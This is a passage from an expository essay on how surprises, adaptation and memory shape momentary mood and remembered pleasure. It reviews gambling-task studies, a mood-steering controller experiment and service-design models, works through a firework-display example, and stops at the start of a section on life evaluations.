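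Larger rewards may also improve mood less than the example assumes. *Momentary subjective well-being depends on learning and not reward* (Blain and Rutledge, 2020) used a learning task in which the size of a reward was unrelated to its probability. People's happiness depended on surprises about how likely a reward was, and these surprises helped them learn the task. Surprises that were irrelevant to learning, such as an unusually large prize, had no detectable effect on happiness. If this holds elsewhere, increasing a reward each time might do little for a person's mood unless they also learned something from it.

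People also differ in how strongly they react to surprises. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Dissociable roles of reward prediction error in the contrasting mood dynamics*, fitted the equation to 1,142 people, including 116 patients with mood or anxiety disorders. Among both the patients and the other participants, people with more depression-specific symptoms reacted less. The same series of pleasant surprises would therefore lift their mood less.

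All of these studies asked about mood in general, not about how much people liked what had just happened. A player can enjoy a win and still be in a bad mood. The rewards were also small sums of money or points, so the results may not apply to a film or a spicy curry.

### A program that enlarged the surprises

If surprises lift mood, a program could steer a person's mood by adjusting those surprises. Keren, Zheng and colleagues (2021) built such a program in *The temporal representation of experience in subjective mood*. Their participants played 81 rounds of a similar gambling game, which had three versions, and rated their mood 34 times over about 15 minutes.

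| Version | Adults | Surprises |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 60 (67 in the paper's table of participants) | Varied randomly between −2.5 and +2.5 points |
| Structured | 89 | +5 in the first block of 27 rounds, −5 in the second, +5 in the third |
| Adaptive | 80 | Calculated from each player's mood ratings to push mood up, then down, then up |

Another 72 adolescents, 43 of whom had a diagnosis of depression, played the adaptive version in a brain scanner. In the structured and adaptive versions, 30 percent of the rounds had a smaller surprise in the opposite direction to make the outcomes hard to predict.

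The adaptive version used a *closed-loop controller*, a program that measures a result, compares it with a target and adjusts its next action accordingly. Thermostats work on the same principle. After each mood rating, the program calculated the gap between the player's mood and the target, as a fraction of the scale. The target was the top of the scale in the first and third blocks and the bottom in the second. The program then set the next surprise:

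size of surprise = 14 × current gap + sum of the gaps so far in this block

If a player's first rating in the block was 60 percent of the way up the scale, the gap was 0.4 and the next surprise was 14 × 0.4 + 0.4 = 6 points. If the second rating was also 60 percent, the surprise grew to 6.4, and a third rating of 60 percent raised it to 6.8. If the second rating was 80 percent instead, the surprise shrank to 3.4. Players whose mood did not respond therefore got larger and larger surprises, though no one had planned this escalation.

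The controller in the adaptive version moved mood more than the fixed surprises in the structured version did. In the first block, the average standardized effect size for raising mood was 0.92 in the adaptive version and 0.56 in the structured one. The controller then lowered mood by 1.75 and raised it again by 1.45. Afterwards, only 7 of the 72 adolescents agreed that the game had been unfair.

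This is good evidence that a program can change someone's mood for a few minutes by reacting to their ratings. It is weaker evidence that the program could keep them happy, because each block lasted only about five minutes and the large rise in the third block started from the low mood that the second had produced.

### Whether early events count for more

Keren and colleagues used these games to test whether recent events influence mood the most. In the standard equation, the expected value on each trial is the average of the two outcomes on the screen. Their alternative, the *primacy model*, instead uses the average of everything the player has received so far.

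This change gives early outcomes more influence, because they enter more of the averages. The first outcome makes up the whole expectation on trial 2, half on trial 3 and a third on trial 4. Suppose again that half of each trial's effect carries over to the next. By trial 4, the first outcome has a combined weight through these expectations of (0.25 × 1) + (0.5 × ½) + ⅓, or about 0.83. The second outcome has a weight of 0.58 and the third 0.33.

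The researchers had each model predict every mood rating from the ratings before it, and compared the errors.

| Group | Median error, primacy model | Median error, standard model | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.0165 | 0.0171 | 3.5% lower |
| Structured | 0.0088 | 0.0097 | 9% lower |
| Adaptive, adults | 0.0137 | 0.0160 | 14% lower |
| Adaptive, adolescents | 0.0066 | 0.0077 | 14% lower |

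(The errors are mean squared errors, so large misses count heavily.)

The primacy model did better in every group, including the depressed adolescents. It also beat several modified versions of the standard model, such as one that learned the chance of winning from experience.

The primacy model also includes surprises, which give more weight to recent outcomes, so Keren and colleagues don't simply conclude that early events matter more than recent ones. They do report that expectations had a larger weight than surprises, whereas Rutledge and colleagues found the reverse. But the two models define "expectation" differently. In Rutledge and colleagues' model, it is the value of the gamble on the screen, and a promising gamble sets a standard that the outcome may fail to meet. In Keren and colleagues' model, it is the average outcome so far, and a good average may reflect a game that is going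 well, which could itself keep a player cheerful.

Reviewers of Keren and colleagues' paper suggested several other explanations for the apparent influence of early events. Bad surprises might affect mood for longer than good ones, and every player in the structured and adaptive games had the good and bad blocks in the same order. Players might also respond less to each new surprise, so that the first few move their mood the most. Keren and colleagues reply that the primacy model also did better in the random game, which had no blocks. But its advantage there was only 3.5 percent and barely reached statistical significance.

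Some of the models that Carrillo and colleagues review include a "rosy outlook", in which a good mood makes the next outcome seem better. A lucky start could then improve how a player sees the rest of the game, even if the memory of the first wins fades quickly.

### Mood sinks during dull tasks

Mood also tends to fall during experiments, whatever the task. *A highly replicable decline in mood during rest and simple tasks* (Jangraw, Keren and colleagues, 2023) found this in 19 groups totalling 28,482 people. Several of the researchers had also worked on the primacy study. Among 886 online participants, mood fell by an average of 1.89 percent of the scale per minute, or 13.8 percent over the first 7.3 minutes. It fell at a similar rate whether people were resting, pressing a button in time with a moving cross, or playing a gambling game in which the surprises averaged zero. Among people who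 played the phone game, mood fell about half as fast.

This decline could make early events look more important than they are. Players in the random version of Keren and colleagues' game also became less happy over time. A model that averages the whole game changes slowly, so it might follow a gradual decline better than one that depends mainly on the last few rounds. Neither main model included a separate term for time. When Jangraw and colleagues added one to a mood model for the phone game, its median prediction error fell by about 3 percent, from 0.336 to 0.325 percent. That improvement is close to the primacy model's whole advantage in the random game, although the two figures come from different data and aren't strictly comparable.

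Gradual decline can't easily explain the larger advantages in the other two games, where mood went up as well as down, but those games have the problems that the reviewers raised. More recent studies don't settle the matter. Wang and colleagues added a term for time to the standard equation, and it fitted well. Carrillo and colleagues gave 163 volunteers three tasks, twice, two weeks apart, and found that models with fading memory described their moods accurately, but none of the ten models they compared was a primacy model. A fair test would add the same time term to both kinds of model and vary the order of the good and bad blocks.

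If a person's mood would otherwise have declined, rising stimulation that keeps it level is having an effect, even though the ratings look flat. But mood doesn't always decline. When Jangraw and colleagues gave 450 people seven minutes to do whatever they liked, their average mood went from 65.7 to 66.6 percent, a difference that could be due to chance. People who are free to stop a dull task may not need stronger stimulation to maintain their mood.

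The decline may reflect people settling down rather than becoming less happy. In *Emotions and individual differences shape human foraging under threat*, ratings of both excitement and stress fell over the course of a task, and the researchers suggest that people become less aroused rather than less positive.

### Choosing between described sequences

When people choose in advance, they often want things to improve over time. In *Preferences for Sequences of Outcomes* (1993), the economist George Loewenstein and the decision theorist Drazen Prelec asked people to choose between free dinners. Eighty-six percent preferred a fancy French restaurant to a local Greek one. Of those, 80 percent wanted the French dinner in one month rather than two. But when the choice was between two sequences containing both dinners, 57 percent chose the Greek dinner in the first month and the French dinner in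 the second.

People who only wanted good things early would have put the French dinner first both times. Loewenstein and Prelec think seeing the dinners as a sequence changes what people want. Saving the better dinner for last gives them something to look forward to and avoids a disappointing contrast at the end. The preference for improvement weakens when the events are far enough apart to seem unrelated.

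The speed of improvement also matters. In *Velocity Relation* (1991), Christopher Hsee and Robert Abelson had people judge outcomes that changed at different rates, such as a student's standing in a class, and found that people were more satisfied with faster improvement even when the total improvement was the same. This resembles the happiness equation. If a person expects today's outcome to match yesterday's, the surprise equals the change since yesterday, so a faster rise brings a larger surprise each day.

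But these are mostly judgements about imagined situations. People can see the whole sequence at once, and they may choose the improving one because they believe saving the best for last is sensible. They may not enjoy it more when it happens.

### Living through the sequence

Experiments in which people go through the sequence are more informative, especially when the rising and falling versions contain the same moments in a different order, so that their average and peak stimulation are the same. In the cold-water experiment, by contrast, the gentler ending also lowered the average discomfort.

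In *Combining Experiences over Time* (1998), the psychologist Dan Ariely gave people painful heat in one experiment and painful pressure in another, with the intensity rising, falling or staying level in different trials. After each trial, they rated the pain as a whole. The ratings depended mainly on the final intensity and on whether the pain was getting better or worse during the second half. People rated pain that grew as worse than pain that eased. Duration made little difference when the intensity was fairly constant but did affect the ratings when the intensity changed, so duration neglect has limits.

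Zachary Zenko, Panteleimon Ekkekakis and Ariely tested the same idea with exercise in *Can You Have Your Vigorous Exercise and Enjoy It Too?* (2016). They randomly assigned 46 adults to one of two 15-minute sessions on a recumbent exercise bike. In one session the resistance rose steadily from zero to 120 percent of each person's ventilatory threshold, the intensity at which breathing becomes markedly harder. In the other it fell from 120 percent to zero. People whose session got easier felt better after exercising, remembered it as more pleasant and expected to enjoy it more in future. The change in each person's pleasure during the session accounted for 35 to 46 percent of the variation in remembered and expected pleasure, measured from 15 minutes to seven days later.

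In both experiments, people remembered the experience more favorably when stimulation fell over time. Strong heat and hard pedalling are unpleasant, so people feel better as the intensity drops. Rising stimulation improves the memory only while the person likes each increase, as they might with something pleasant, such as music, until it becomes too loud.

These results suggest that memory does more than average the intensity of the stimulation. They don't separate the effect of the trend from the effect of the ending, because an improving experience has both a better trend and a better ending. The same stimulation may also have felt different in the two orders, since a moderate pain can be a relief after a severe one and alarming after a mild one. Some of the difference in the ratings may therefore come from what people felt at the time rather than how they remembered it.

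In *Choice Mechanisms for Past, Temporally Extended Outcomes* (2015), Martin Vestergaard and Wolfram Schultz studied how people choose between experiences they have already had. People watched virtual coins of different values appear one after another in a fast gambling game, then chose between the sequences they had seen. The researchers used auctions to measure how much each person valued each coin. People systematically preferred sequences that rose in value to sequences that fell, even when the falling sequence was worth more overall.

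Vestergaard and Schultz explain this with a *leaky integrator*, a running total that loses part of its value at each step, like the forgetting factor in the happiness equation. Suppose one sequence of coins is worth 1, 3, 5 and another is worth 6, 3, 1, so the second has the higher total, 10 against 9. If half the running total leaks away before each new coin, the first sequence ends at 6.75 and the second at 4. If a tenth leaks away, the second ends slightly higher, at 8.56 against 8.51. In the experiment, people with a slower leak made fewer of these mistakes.

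The people who viewed the coins had experienced both sequences, so their choices are stronger evidence about memory than the restaurant choices are. They also show that a preference for growth can leave people worse off, since someone who picks the growing coins ends up with less, while someone who saves the French dinner for last still gets both dinners.

### Where feeling and memory agree

Evidence on both momentary and remembered pleasure suggests that people respond to improvement as well as to the level they have reached. A prize that beats expectations lifts a player's mood more than one that meets them, and people remember a workout more fondly if it gets easier than if it gets harder. Of these experiments, the cycling study links the two most directly, because it recorded how pleasure changed during the exercise and then asked people to look back on it.

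Stopping rising stimulation can harm both momentary and remembered pleasure. When a commuter stops giving a busker coins, the busker feels worse that morning than he did before the first coin, and an episode that ends with such a drop is likely to leave a worse memory. A rising schedule can therefore be hard to end well. Reducing it gradually would make each disappointment smaller, but the experience would still end on a decline.

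The models differ on how much early rewards count. Suppose a player wins prizes of 2, 5 and 8 points. Saving the 8 for last gives a higher score under both the peak-end rule and the leaky integrator. But in the primacy model, with the early weights calculated above, the expectation part of mood on the next trial is 10.25 if the 8 comes first and 7.25 if it comes last.

Both could be right, because one concerns mood during the session and the other the rating people give afterwards. Guests at a games night might be happier for most of the evening if the best game comes first, but keener to come back if it comes last.

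## What does the same stimulation earn when it rises, stays flat or falls?

In experiments on rising and falling sequences, it is hard to tell how much of the difference comes from what people felt and how much from what they remembered. We can separate the two by using a rule for adaptation to calculate how each moment feels, then scoring the same moments in several ways. The numbers in this example are invented, but the rule comes from research on service design, which studies how businesses should arrange experiences such as concerts, museum tours and spa treatments.

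### Three firework displays

Suppose a village has 36 rockets for a six-minute firework display. The organizers could fire one rocket in the first minute and increase the number by two each minute, finishing with eleven. They could also fire six every minute, or start with eleven and decrease the number by two each minute, finishing with one.

Let s (for stimulation) be the number of rockets in a given minute. The reference level b is the number of rockets a minute that the crowd is used to, and it starts at 0. Felt pleasure v is the gap between the two, and after each minute the reference level moves halfway towards what the crowd has just seen:

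v = s − b

new b = b + ½(s − b)

In the second minute of the rising display, for example, the crowd is used to half a rocket and sees three, so felt pleasure, v, is 3 − 0.5 = 2.5. The reference level then rises to 1.75. A negative v means the crowd is disappointed.

| Display | | Min. 1 | Min. 2 | Min. 3 | Min. 4 | Min. 5 | Min. 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rising | Rockets | 1 | 3 | 5 | 7 | 9 | 11 |
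| | Used to | 0 | 0.5 | 1.75 | 3.38 | 5.19 | 7.09 |
| | Felt pleasure | 1 | 2.5 | 3.25 | 3.63 | 3.81 | 3.91 |
| Flat | Rockets | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| | Used to | 0 | 3 | 4.5 | 5.25 | 5.63 | 5.81 |
| | Felt pleasure | 6 | 3 | 1.5 | 0.75 | 0.38 | 0.19 |
| Falling | Rockets | 11 | 9 | 7 | 5 | 3 | 1 |
| | Used to | 0 | 5.5 | 7.25 | 7.13 | 6.06 | 4.53 |
| | Felt pleasure | 11 | 3.5 | −0.25 | −2.13 | −3.06 | −3.53 |

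The rising display feels better every minute, but by less and less. Adding two rockets a minute would never lift felt pleasure above 4, however long the display went on, because at that point the reference level would also be rising by two a minute. The crowd's pleasure late in a long display therefore depends on how fast the number of rockets is growing and hardly at all on how many there are.

The next table shows scores for the three displays. The session total is the sum of felt pleasure up to the end of the sixth minute. The fading-memory score gives the last minute full weight and halves the weight for each minute before it.

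| Display | Session total | Peak-end score | Fading-memory score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rising | 18.1 | 3.9 | 7.3 |
| Flat | 11.8 | 3.1 | 1.1 |
| Falling | 5.5 | 3.7 | −5.1 |

The rising display scores highest on all three measures. Its peak-end score is only slightly above that of the falling display, whose opening eleven rockets are the most exciting moment in any of the displays.

The table has no column for life evaluation because nobody can calculate one from these profiles. A villager might move up a step on the ladder because the display was the first since a flood, and the rule doesn't account for such events. Calculating a life evaluation from six minutes of pleasure would require a further assumption about how one affects the other, and that assumption would determine the result.

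### Why the rising display has the highest total

The session total has a simple formula. Let α be the adaptation rate, the fraction of the gap that the reference level closes each minute, which is ½ here. Since the gap is the same thing as felt pleasure, each minute's change in the reference level is

new b − b = αv

Adding up these changes over the whole session gives the final reference level minus the starting level, which was 0. So

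final b = α × (sum of v)

sum of v = final b / α

The crowd ends the rising display used to 9.05 rockets a minute, the flat one used to 5.91 and the falling one used to 2.77. Dividing these levels by the adaptation rate, ½, gives session totals of 18.1, 11.8 and 5.5. Under this rule, the session total measures only how much the crowd has got used to by the end.

The formula also limits the total from a flat display. At six rockets a minute, the reference level can never rise above 6, so the total can never exceed 12. The crowd has felt 10.5 of that after three minutes, and another hour of rockets would add less than 0.2 to the six-minute total.

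Order matters because each rocket raises the reference level and so reduces the pleasure of later minutes. A rocket in the sixth and last minute adds 1 to the total. A rocket in the fifth minute also adds 1, but it raises the reference level by ½ and so takes ½ off the pleasure of the sixth, for a net contribution of ½. A rocket in the fourth minute contributes ¼, and the contribution continues to halve with each earlier minute. These are the same weights as in the fading-memory score, so a crowd that adapts and remembers everything equally gives the rising display 18.1, the same score as a crowd that never adapts but forgets half of what it felt with each passing minute.

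*The Design of Experiential Services with Acclimation and Memory Decay* (Das Gupta, Karmarkar and Roels, 2016) reports the general version of this result, that adaptation alone and forgetting alone lead to the same design. A preference for a rising sequence therefore doesn't by itself show whether people adapted to it or forgot the beginning.

The size of the advantage depends on how fast people adapt:

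| Adaptation rate | Rising | Flat | Falling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (no adaptation) | 36 | 36 | 36 |
| 0.1 | 31.0 | 28.1 | 25.3 |
| 0.5 | 18.1 | 11.8 | 5.5 |
| 1 (full adaptation every minute) | 11 | 6 | 1 |

### After the last rocket

These totals stop at the end of the sixth minute, when the crowd is still used to fireworks. There are no rockets in the seventh minute, so felt pleasure after the rising display is 0 − 9.05 = −9.05. The reference level and the disappointment then both halve every minute.

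| Display | Total after min. 6 | After min. 7 | After min. 8 | After min. 10 | Eventually |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rising | 18.1 | 9.0 | 4.5 | 1.1 | 0 |
| Flat | 11.8 | 5.9 | 3.0 | 0.7 | 0 |
| Falling | 5.5 | 2.8 | 1.4 | 0.3 | 0 |

All three totals end at zero. Each point of pleasure raises the reference level by half a point, and each point of disappointment lowers it by half a point. If the level starts at 0 and eventually returns there, its total rise equals its total fall, so total pleasure equals total disappointment. This holds for any number of rockets in any order. Under this rule, the order changes the total only because scoring stops before the crowd has finished adapting back.

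Winding down slowly doesn't avoid the aftermath. After the rising display, the organizers could keep firing just enough rockets to stop the crowd from falling more than one point below neutral. That would take about 17 more minutes and 69 more rockets, and the disappointment would still add up to 18.1.

A remembered rating is even more sensitive to when the window ends. If people count the first dark minute as part of the evening, the rising display's most intense moment and its final moment are both −9.0, so its peak-end score falls from 3.9 to −9.0. The flat display scores about 0 and the falling one 4.1. The falling display now scores highest because its stimulation had already declined gradually before the dark.

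Zero is a bleak result, and it depends on complete adaptation, meaning that anything the crowd is fully used to gives no pleasure at all. Suppose instead that felt pleasure is

v = s − kb

where k is between 0 and 1. The reference level still starts and ends at 0, so all the gaps s − b must add up to zero, which means that the sum of b over all time equals the sum of s, or 36. The total is therefore 36 − 36k, or (1 − k) × 36. In the example of the busker and the commuter, a pound of surprise was worth four times as much as an expected pound, which corresponds to k = ¾. At that value, the session totals are 22.6 for rising, 17.9 for flat and 13.1 for falling, and each display totals 9 once the aftermath is over. More rockets now do some lasting good, but their order still makes no difference in the long run.

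The order affects the eventual total if disappointment hurts more than an equal amount of pleasure pleases, which economists call *loss aversion*. With complete adaptation and disappointments that count double, the eventual totals are −18.1 for rising, −14.5 for falling and −11.8 for flat. The rising display has the lowest total because it produces the most pleasure, and the crowd later feels an equal amount of disappointment, which counts double. The totals are the same if losses count normally but the reference level falls half as fast as it rises, because the disappointment then lasts longer.

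A memory may also be pleasant in itself. Baucells and Bellezza (2016), in *Temporal Profiles of Instant Utility During Anticipation, Event, and Recall*, add up the pleasure of anticipating, experiencing and remembering an event. They use the same kind of adaptation rule until the event ends, then freeze the reference level. The person keeps savouring the memory, less intensely over time, and a good dinner never leaves them feeling worse than neutral. They acknowledge that a decaying reference level would be more realistic, but they freeze it because otherwise they can't obtain a formula for the total pleasure.

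Freezing it removes the aftermath by assumption, while the firework rule leaves out the pleasure of remembering. Which omission matters more probably depends on the experience. Baucells and Bellezza's model predicts that people enjoy something small, like an ice cream, mostly while it lasts, but get most of a honeymoon's pleasure afterwards. A drug that leaves its user feeling worse than before is closer to the firework rule.

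### The cost of steady pleasure

To keep felt pleasure at 4 for the whole display, the organizers must fire four more rockets each minute than the crowd is used to. Four points of pleasure raise the reference level by two each minute, so the number of rockets must also rise by two each minute: 4, 6, 8, 10, 12, 14 and so on.

In general, felt pleasure stays at c only if stimulation rises by αc each period. To sustain twice as much pleasure, the organizers would have to start with twice as many rockets and make each minute's increase twice as large. The total number of rockets grows faster than the duration. Keeping pleasure at 4 takes 54 rockets for six minutes and 180 for twelve, more than three times as many for twice the total pleasure.

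The crowd's six ratings are all 4, so someone who saw only the ratings could not tell that the number of rockets had more than tripled.

If the organizers' equipment can fire at most 14 rockets a minute, they reach that limit in the sixth minute. In the seventh, the crowd is used to 12 and sees 14, so felt pleasure falls to 2, then to 1, then to ½. Firing 14 rockets a minute from then on, even forever, would add only 4 points in total. No schedule with the same ceiling can total more than 14 / ½ = 28 points, because the crowd can't get used to more than 14 rockets a minute. If the organizers stop after a long time at the ceiling, felt pleasure drops to about −14 in the next minute, and the crowd loses about 28 points in total as it readjusts.

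With partial adaptation, the stimulation needed to keep pleasure constant eventually levels off. At k = ¾, holding felt pleasure at 4 takes 4, 5.5, 6.8, 8 and 9 rockets in the first five minutes, but never more than 16 a minute however long the display lasts. In general, the limit for a constant pleasure c is c / (1 − k). A person therefore needs an endlessly rising dose to keep the same pleasure only if they adapt completely, and a short experiment could easily fail to distinguish this from adapting most of the way.

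### One burst at the end

Suppose the organizers fire no rockets for five minutes and then eleven in the sixth. The crowd is used to no rockets, so felt pleasure in the last minute is 11. That minute is both the peak and the end, so the peak-end score is 11. This is nearly three times the score of the full rising display, with less than a third of the rockets. The fading-memory score is also 11, compared with 7.3 for the rising display.

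The session total is also 11, but the rising display does better on this measure, with 18.1. The 25 rockets it fires before the last minute add 7.1 points to the session total and take the same amount off the peak-end score. Organizers who wanted a good peak-end score would not buy those rockets.

The burst depends on the crowd staying and on five dark minutes feeling neutral, though they would more likely be boring. The rule also treats the eleventh rocket in a minute as just as exciting as the first. By that logic, the best display fires all 36 rockets in the last minute and scores 36 on every measure. Published models rule this out either by fixing the activities and letting the designer choose only their order, or by assuming that each extra unit of stimulation adds less pleasure than the one before.

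### Why long experiences should dip

Roels (2019), in *Optimal Structure of Experiential Services*, reviews models of this kind, in which a business wants its customers to leave with the best possible memory of a visit. His customers adapt by the same rule as the crowd, and their satisfaction is a fading-memory score. If customers only adapt or only forget, he finds that a rising order of activities is generally best. If they do both, the best order can be U-shaped, so that the visit starts fairly well, gets worse and then improves steeply until the end. Das Gupta and colleagues conclude that short experiences should improve throughout and long ones should follow a U.

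The firework numbers show where the dip comes from. On the fading-memory score, a rocket in the last minute is worth 1. A rocket in the fifth minute gives a point of pleasure that memory has halved, but it also takes half a point off the last minute, so it is worth nothing. A rocket in the fourth minute gives a quarter of a point. It takes half a point off the fifth minute, which counts as a quarter after fading, and a quarter of a point off the last, so on balance it is worth −¼. Working back to the start gives these values:

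| Minute | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value of one rocket | −1/8 | −3/16 | −1/4 | −1/4 | 0 | 1 |

If the organizers have to use all six groups of rockets, the largest groups should go last and the smallest should go in the third and fourth minutes, where rockets do the most harm. The middle-sized groups should go at the start, because by the finale the crowd will have forgotten them and will mostly no longer be used to them. One of the best orders is 7, 5, 3, 1, 9, 11, which scores 8.2, compared with 7.3 for the rising display. In a display of four minutes or less, the start is too close to the finale for this to work, and no order beats the rising one.

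When people adapt, the order of activities changes the height of the peak, so two sequences with the same ending can get different peak-end scores. Roels warns that the peak-end rule is "deceptive for design" because it would score them the same, but that holds if each activity gives a fixed amount of pleasure wherever it comes. With adaptation, the arrangement of the six groups with the highest peak-end score is different again: 9, 7, 5, 3, 1, 11.

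| Order | Session total | Peak-end score | Fading-memory score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 3, 5, 7, 9, 11 | 18.1 | 3.9 | 7.3 |
| 7, 5, 3, 1, 9, 11 | 16.7 | 6.2 | 8.2 |
| 9, 7, 5, 3, 1, 11 | 13.6 | 8.7 | 6.6 |

Each order is the best possible on one of the three scores. The organizers use the same 36 rockets every time, so all they give up for a higher remembered rating is some of the crowd's enjoyment during the show. The best order for the peak-end score sets up the finale with three straight minutes of growing disappointment.

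For a long experience, Das Gupta and colleagues also recommend giving most of the time to the activities with the *lowest* service level, so that the climb at the end is steep. This is good advice for a business that profits from what customers remember, but customers might reasonably prefer a shorter visit, since they would spend most of the long one at the lowest service level.

The dip becomes less useful when the designer can choose the activities as well as their order, because there is no longer a leftover group of seven rockets to put at the beginning. Roels shows that if the designer can divide a fixed budget freely among periods, customers who adapt and forget should get more pleasure in each period than in the one before. For one common type of pleasure curve with diminishing returns, stimulation should also rise throughout.

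### Breaks and appetite

These models also include *satiation*, the loss of appetite from recent consumption, which is separate from the reference level. Suppose pleasure is the square root of the amount consumed. A steak worth 9 units gives a hungry diner √9 = 3 points. If he still has 7 units of starter in him, the same steak gives √(9 + 7) − √7, or about 1.35 points.

Satiation can make a pause worthwhile even though the pause gives no pleasure. Roels finds that when satiation wears off at a moderate rate, the best sequence may drop in the middle, or more than once, to let appetite recover. *Determinants of Experienced Utility* (2013) likewise derives both rising sequences and "recharge periods" from six psychological laws of habit formation and satiation. Satiation would change nothing in the firework rule, because every rocket adds the same pleasure no matter how many came before.

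A different model can make the conflict between scores look smaller. An article from Darden, the University of Virginia's business school, summarizes advice on concert set lists from a teaching case by the decision researcher Manel Baucells and Gerry Yemen. They recommend opening with a popular song, playing weaker ones in the middle and finishing strongly, both for enjoyment during the concert and for memory afterwards. According to the article, these two scores are highly correlated. That is compatible with the firework example, where the rising display beats the flat and falling ones on every score. But two scores can rank most sequences similarly and still differ on which is best, and a designer who searches through many sequences for the highest score will end up among those the scores rank differently.

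### Why the best song might go in the middle

Real programmes often place their high point between the start and the end. *A Theory of Interior Peaks* (Li, Dai and Qi, 2021) mentions Michael Jackson's 1993 Super Bowl show, in which "Billie Jean" was the second of five songs. It also cites research at a performing arts venue that found an ideal schedule that peaked partway through. This can't be explained by the U-shaped models, in which the best activity always comes first or last.

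Li and colleagues change one assumption in the model, so that people forget the best activity more slowly than the others. They prove that a peak in the middle is then sometimes optimal, which it never is without this change.

The firework rule gives the same result for a band whose three songs give pleasure of 1, 10 and 11. The audience's memory of the two lesser songs halves with each later song. The columns show how much of the best song's pleasure the audience retains with each later song.

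| Order of songs | Half survives | 90 percent survives | All survives |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 10, 11 | **10.75** | 10.75 | 10.75 |
| 1, 11, 10 | 9.75 | **13.95** | 15.00 |
| 11, 1, 10 | 7.25 | 13.41 | **15.50** |

(The other three orders never come first.)

If the audience forgets a band's best song as quickly as the rest, the band should play it last. If they never forget it, the band can play it first, follow it with a dull song so the audience can recover, and still have a strong finish. If they forget it at a rate between these two, it belongs in the middle. Li and colleagues similarly find that the peak is most likely to come neither first nor last when people forget the best activity at a moderate rate.

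The result also depends on having a good second-best song. Li and colleagues tried many combinations of adaptation and forgetting rates on sets of three activities. With values of 0.1, 2.9 and 3, the best order put the peak in the middle in at least 88 percent of cases, whichever of their mathematical conditions held. With values of 1, 2 and 3, the figure was between 11 and 29 percent. With 1.5, 1.5 and 3, it was at most about 5 percent.

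When a designer can also choose which activities to include, Li and colleagues find that the best selection may combine the most and least enjoyable and skip the ones in between. The negative values in the firework table imply the same thing. In the order 7, 5, 3, 1, 9, 11, replacing the opening seven rockets with a single one would make the show worse but raise the fading-memory score by three quarters of a point.

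These results are derived mathematically from assumptions about customers. Some memory research supports the assumption that people forget high points more slowly. But the theory can put the best song first, last or in the middle depending on the forgetting rate, so it can't predict anything about a particular concert until someone measures that rate.

### Other things the models take for granted

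The firework crowd arrives expecting nothing, but when people look forward to an event, Baucells and Bellezza argue, they start adapting to it immediately and are already used to the idea by the time it starts. They surveyed 373 people who had signed up for an obstacle race. Of those in the first third of their wait, 88 percent rated their excitement at 6 or 7 out of 7, compared with 70 percent in the middle third and 81 percent in the last. The survey compared different people at each stage and didn't track how anyone's excitement changed, but the pattern is consistent with excitement that fades and then returns as the day approaches.

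If the crowd arrives used to four rockets a minute, every display's session total drops by 7.9 points, so the order of the three stays the same. The rising display's peak-end score drops only from 3.9 to 3.8, but the falling display's drops from 3.7 to 1.7 because it depended on an impressive first minute. High expectations are therefore another reason to build up slowly, at least for someone who cares about the rating.

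The crowd also bases its expectations only on what it has already seen. People who notice that each minute brings two more rockets than the last may come to expect the increase, and then it won't surprise them. Roels's chapter includes a model of suspense in which the audience always holds accurate beliefs about how a story might end. A writer can't give this audience surprises that are good on average, because the audience would already expect them. The writer can only control how much the audience's beliefs swing in either direction, and if the audience forgets, the swings should get larger towards the end.

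Another assumption is that everyone adapts and forgets at the same rate. Das Gupta's doctoral dissertation, *The Design of Experiential Service Processes*, shows that the rules for the best order can fail when customers' rates differ. In her numerical tests, the order that was best for the average rates was still a good choice for the group, though that doesn't guarantee a good experience for someone who adapts unusually fast.

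Finally, Roels assumes that customers stay from beginning to end. If the villagers go home after three minutes, the rising display has given them 6.75 points of pleasure, the flat one 10.5 and the falling one 14.25. The rising display doesn't take the lead until the fifth minute.

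## What do life evaluations measure, and does stimulation move them?

The firework rule can't predict where people place themselves on the ladder, because they judge their lives by much more than how they have felt lately. Income, health and education are all associated with people's ladder ratings, while being interviewed on a weekend makes almost no difference. Reducing people's daily stimulation for a few weeks affected their life satisfaction in several experiments, but those experiments did not increase stimulation.

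### What goes into an answer

The ladder's full name is Cantril's Self-Anchoring Scale. It is "self-anchoring" because each person decides what the top and bottom steps stand for. The interviewer defines them only as the best and worst possible lives "for you". Someone who answers has to imagine those two lives and place their current one between them, roughly as if working out

ladder step = 10 × (life now − worst life) / (best life − worst life)

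Suppose a carpenter is asked to rate his life from 0 to 10, and he thinks of it as worth 70, the worst life he could have as worth 0 and the best as worth 100. He answers 7. If his back gives out and his life falls to 60, he answers 6. But he might also answer 6 with a healthy back if his brother buys a house by the sea and the carpenter starts to think of the best life he could have as worth 120, since 70 out of 120 is about 5.8 out of 10.

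When people evaluate their lives, they can compare them with a brother's, with last year or with what they hoped for at twenty. Kahneman and Deaton (2010), in *High income improves evaluation of life but not emotional well-being*, consider the Cantril ladder a serious contender for the best measure of how far people think they are achieving their goals. They suspect that the more common question about life satisfaction reflects more of a person's feelings.

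Some of those feelings are about life itself. *Charting the internal landscape* surveyed 811 American women and reports that how they felt when they thought about the major areas of their lives was an important predictor of life satisfaction, ahead of their demographic details and their feelings during recent activities. A woman could therefore have a pleasant week and still be dissatisfied because thinking about her job makes her miserable. The two measures partly overlap, though, because feeling bad about one's job is close to being dissatisfied with that part of one's life.

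### Weekends, headaches and degrees

Kahneman and Deaton analysed more than 450,000 responses to a Gallup telephone survey of about 1,000 Americans a day in 2008 and 2009. People placed themselves on the ladder and answered yes or no to questions about whether they had felt enjoyment, worry, stress and other emotions during a lot of the previous day. Those who had felt better tended to place themselves higher, but the correlations were all below 0.31, so each measure of feeling shared less than a tenth of its variation with the ladder.

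The researchers also estimated how strongly various circumstances were associated with each score, holding the others constant. The table gives each estimate as a multiple of the estimate for high income, defined as a household income of at least $4,000 a month. High income was associated with a score 0.64 steps higher on the ladder and about 3 percentage points more positive feeling.

| Circumstance | Positive feeling yesterday | Ladder |
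|---|---|---|
| High income | 1 | 1 |
| Weekend | 1.13 | 0.01 |
| College degree | 0.03 | 0.48 |
| Religion important in daily life | 1.16 | 0.35 |
| Caring for an elderly or disabled adult | −0.49 | −0.25 |
| Headache yesterday | −4.45 | −0.78 |
| No time with friends or family yesterday | −7.13 | −0.75 |

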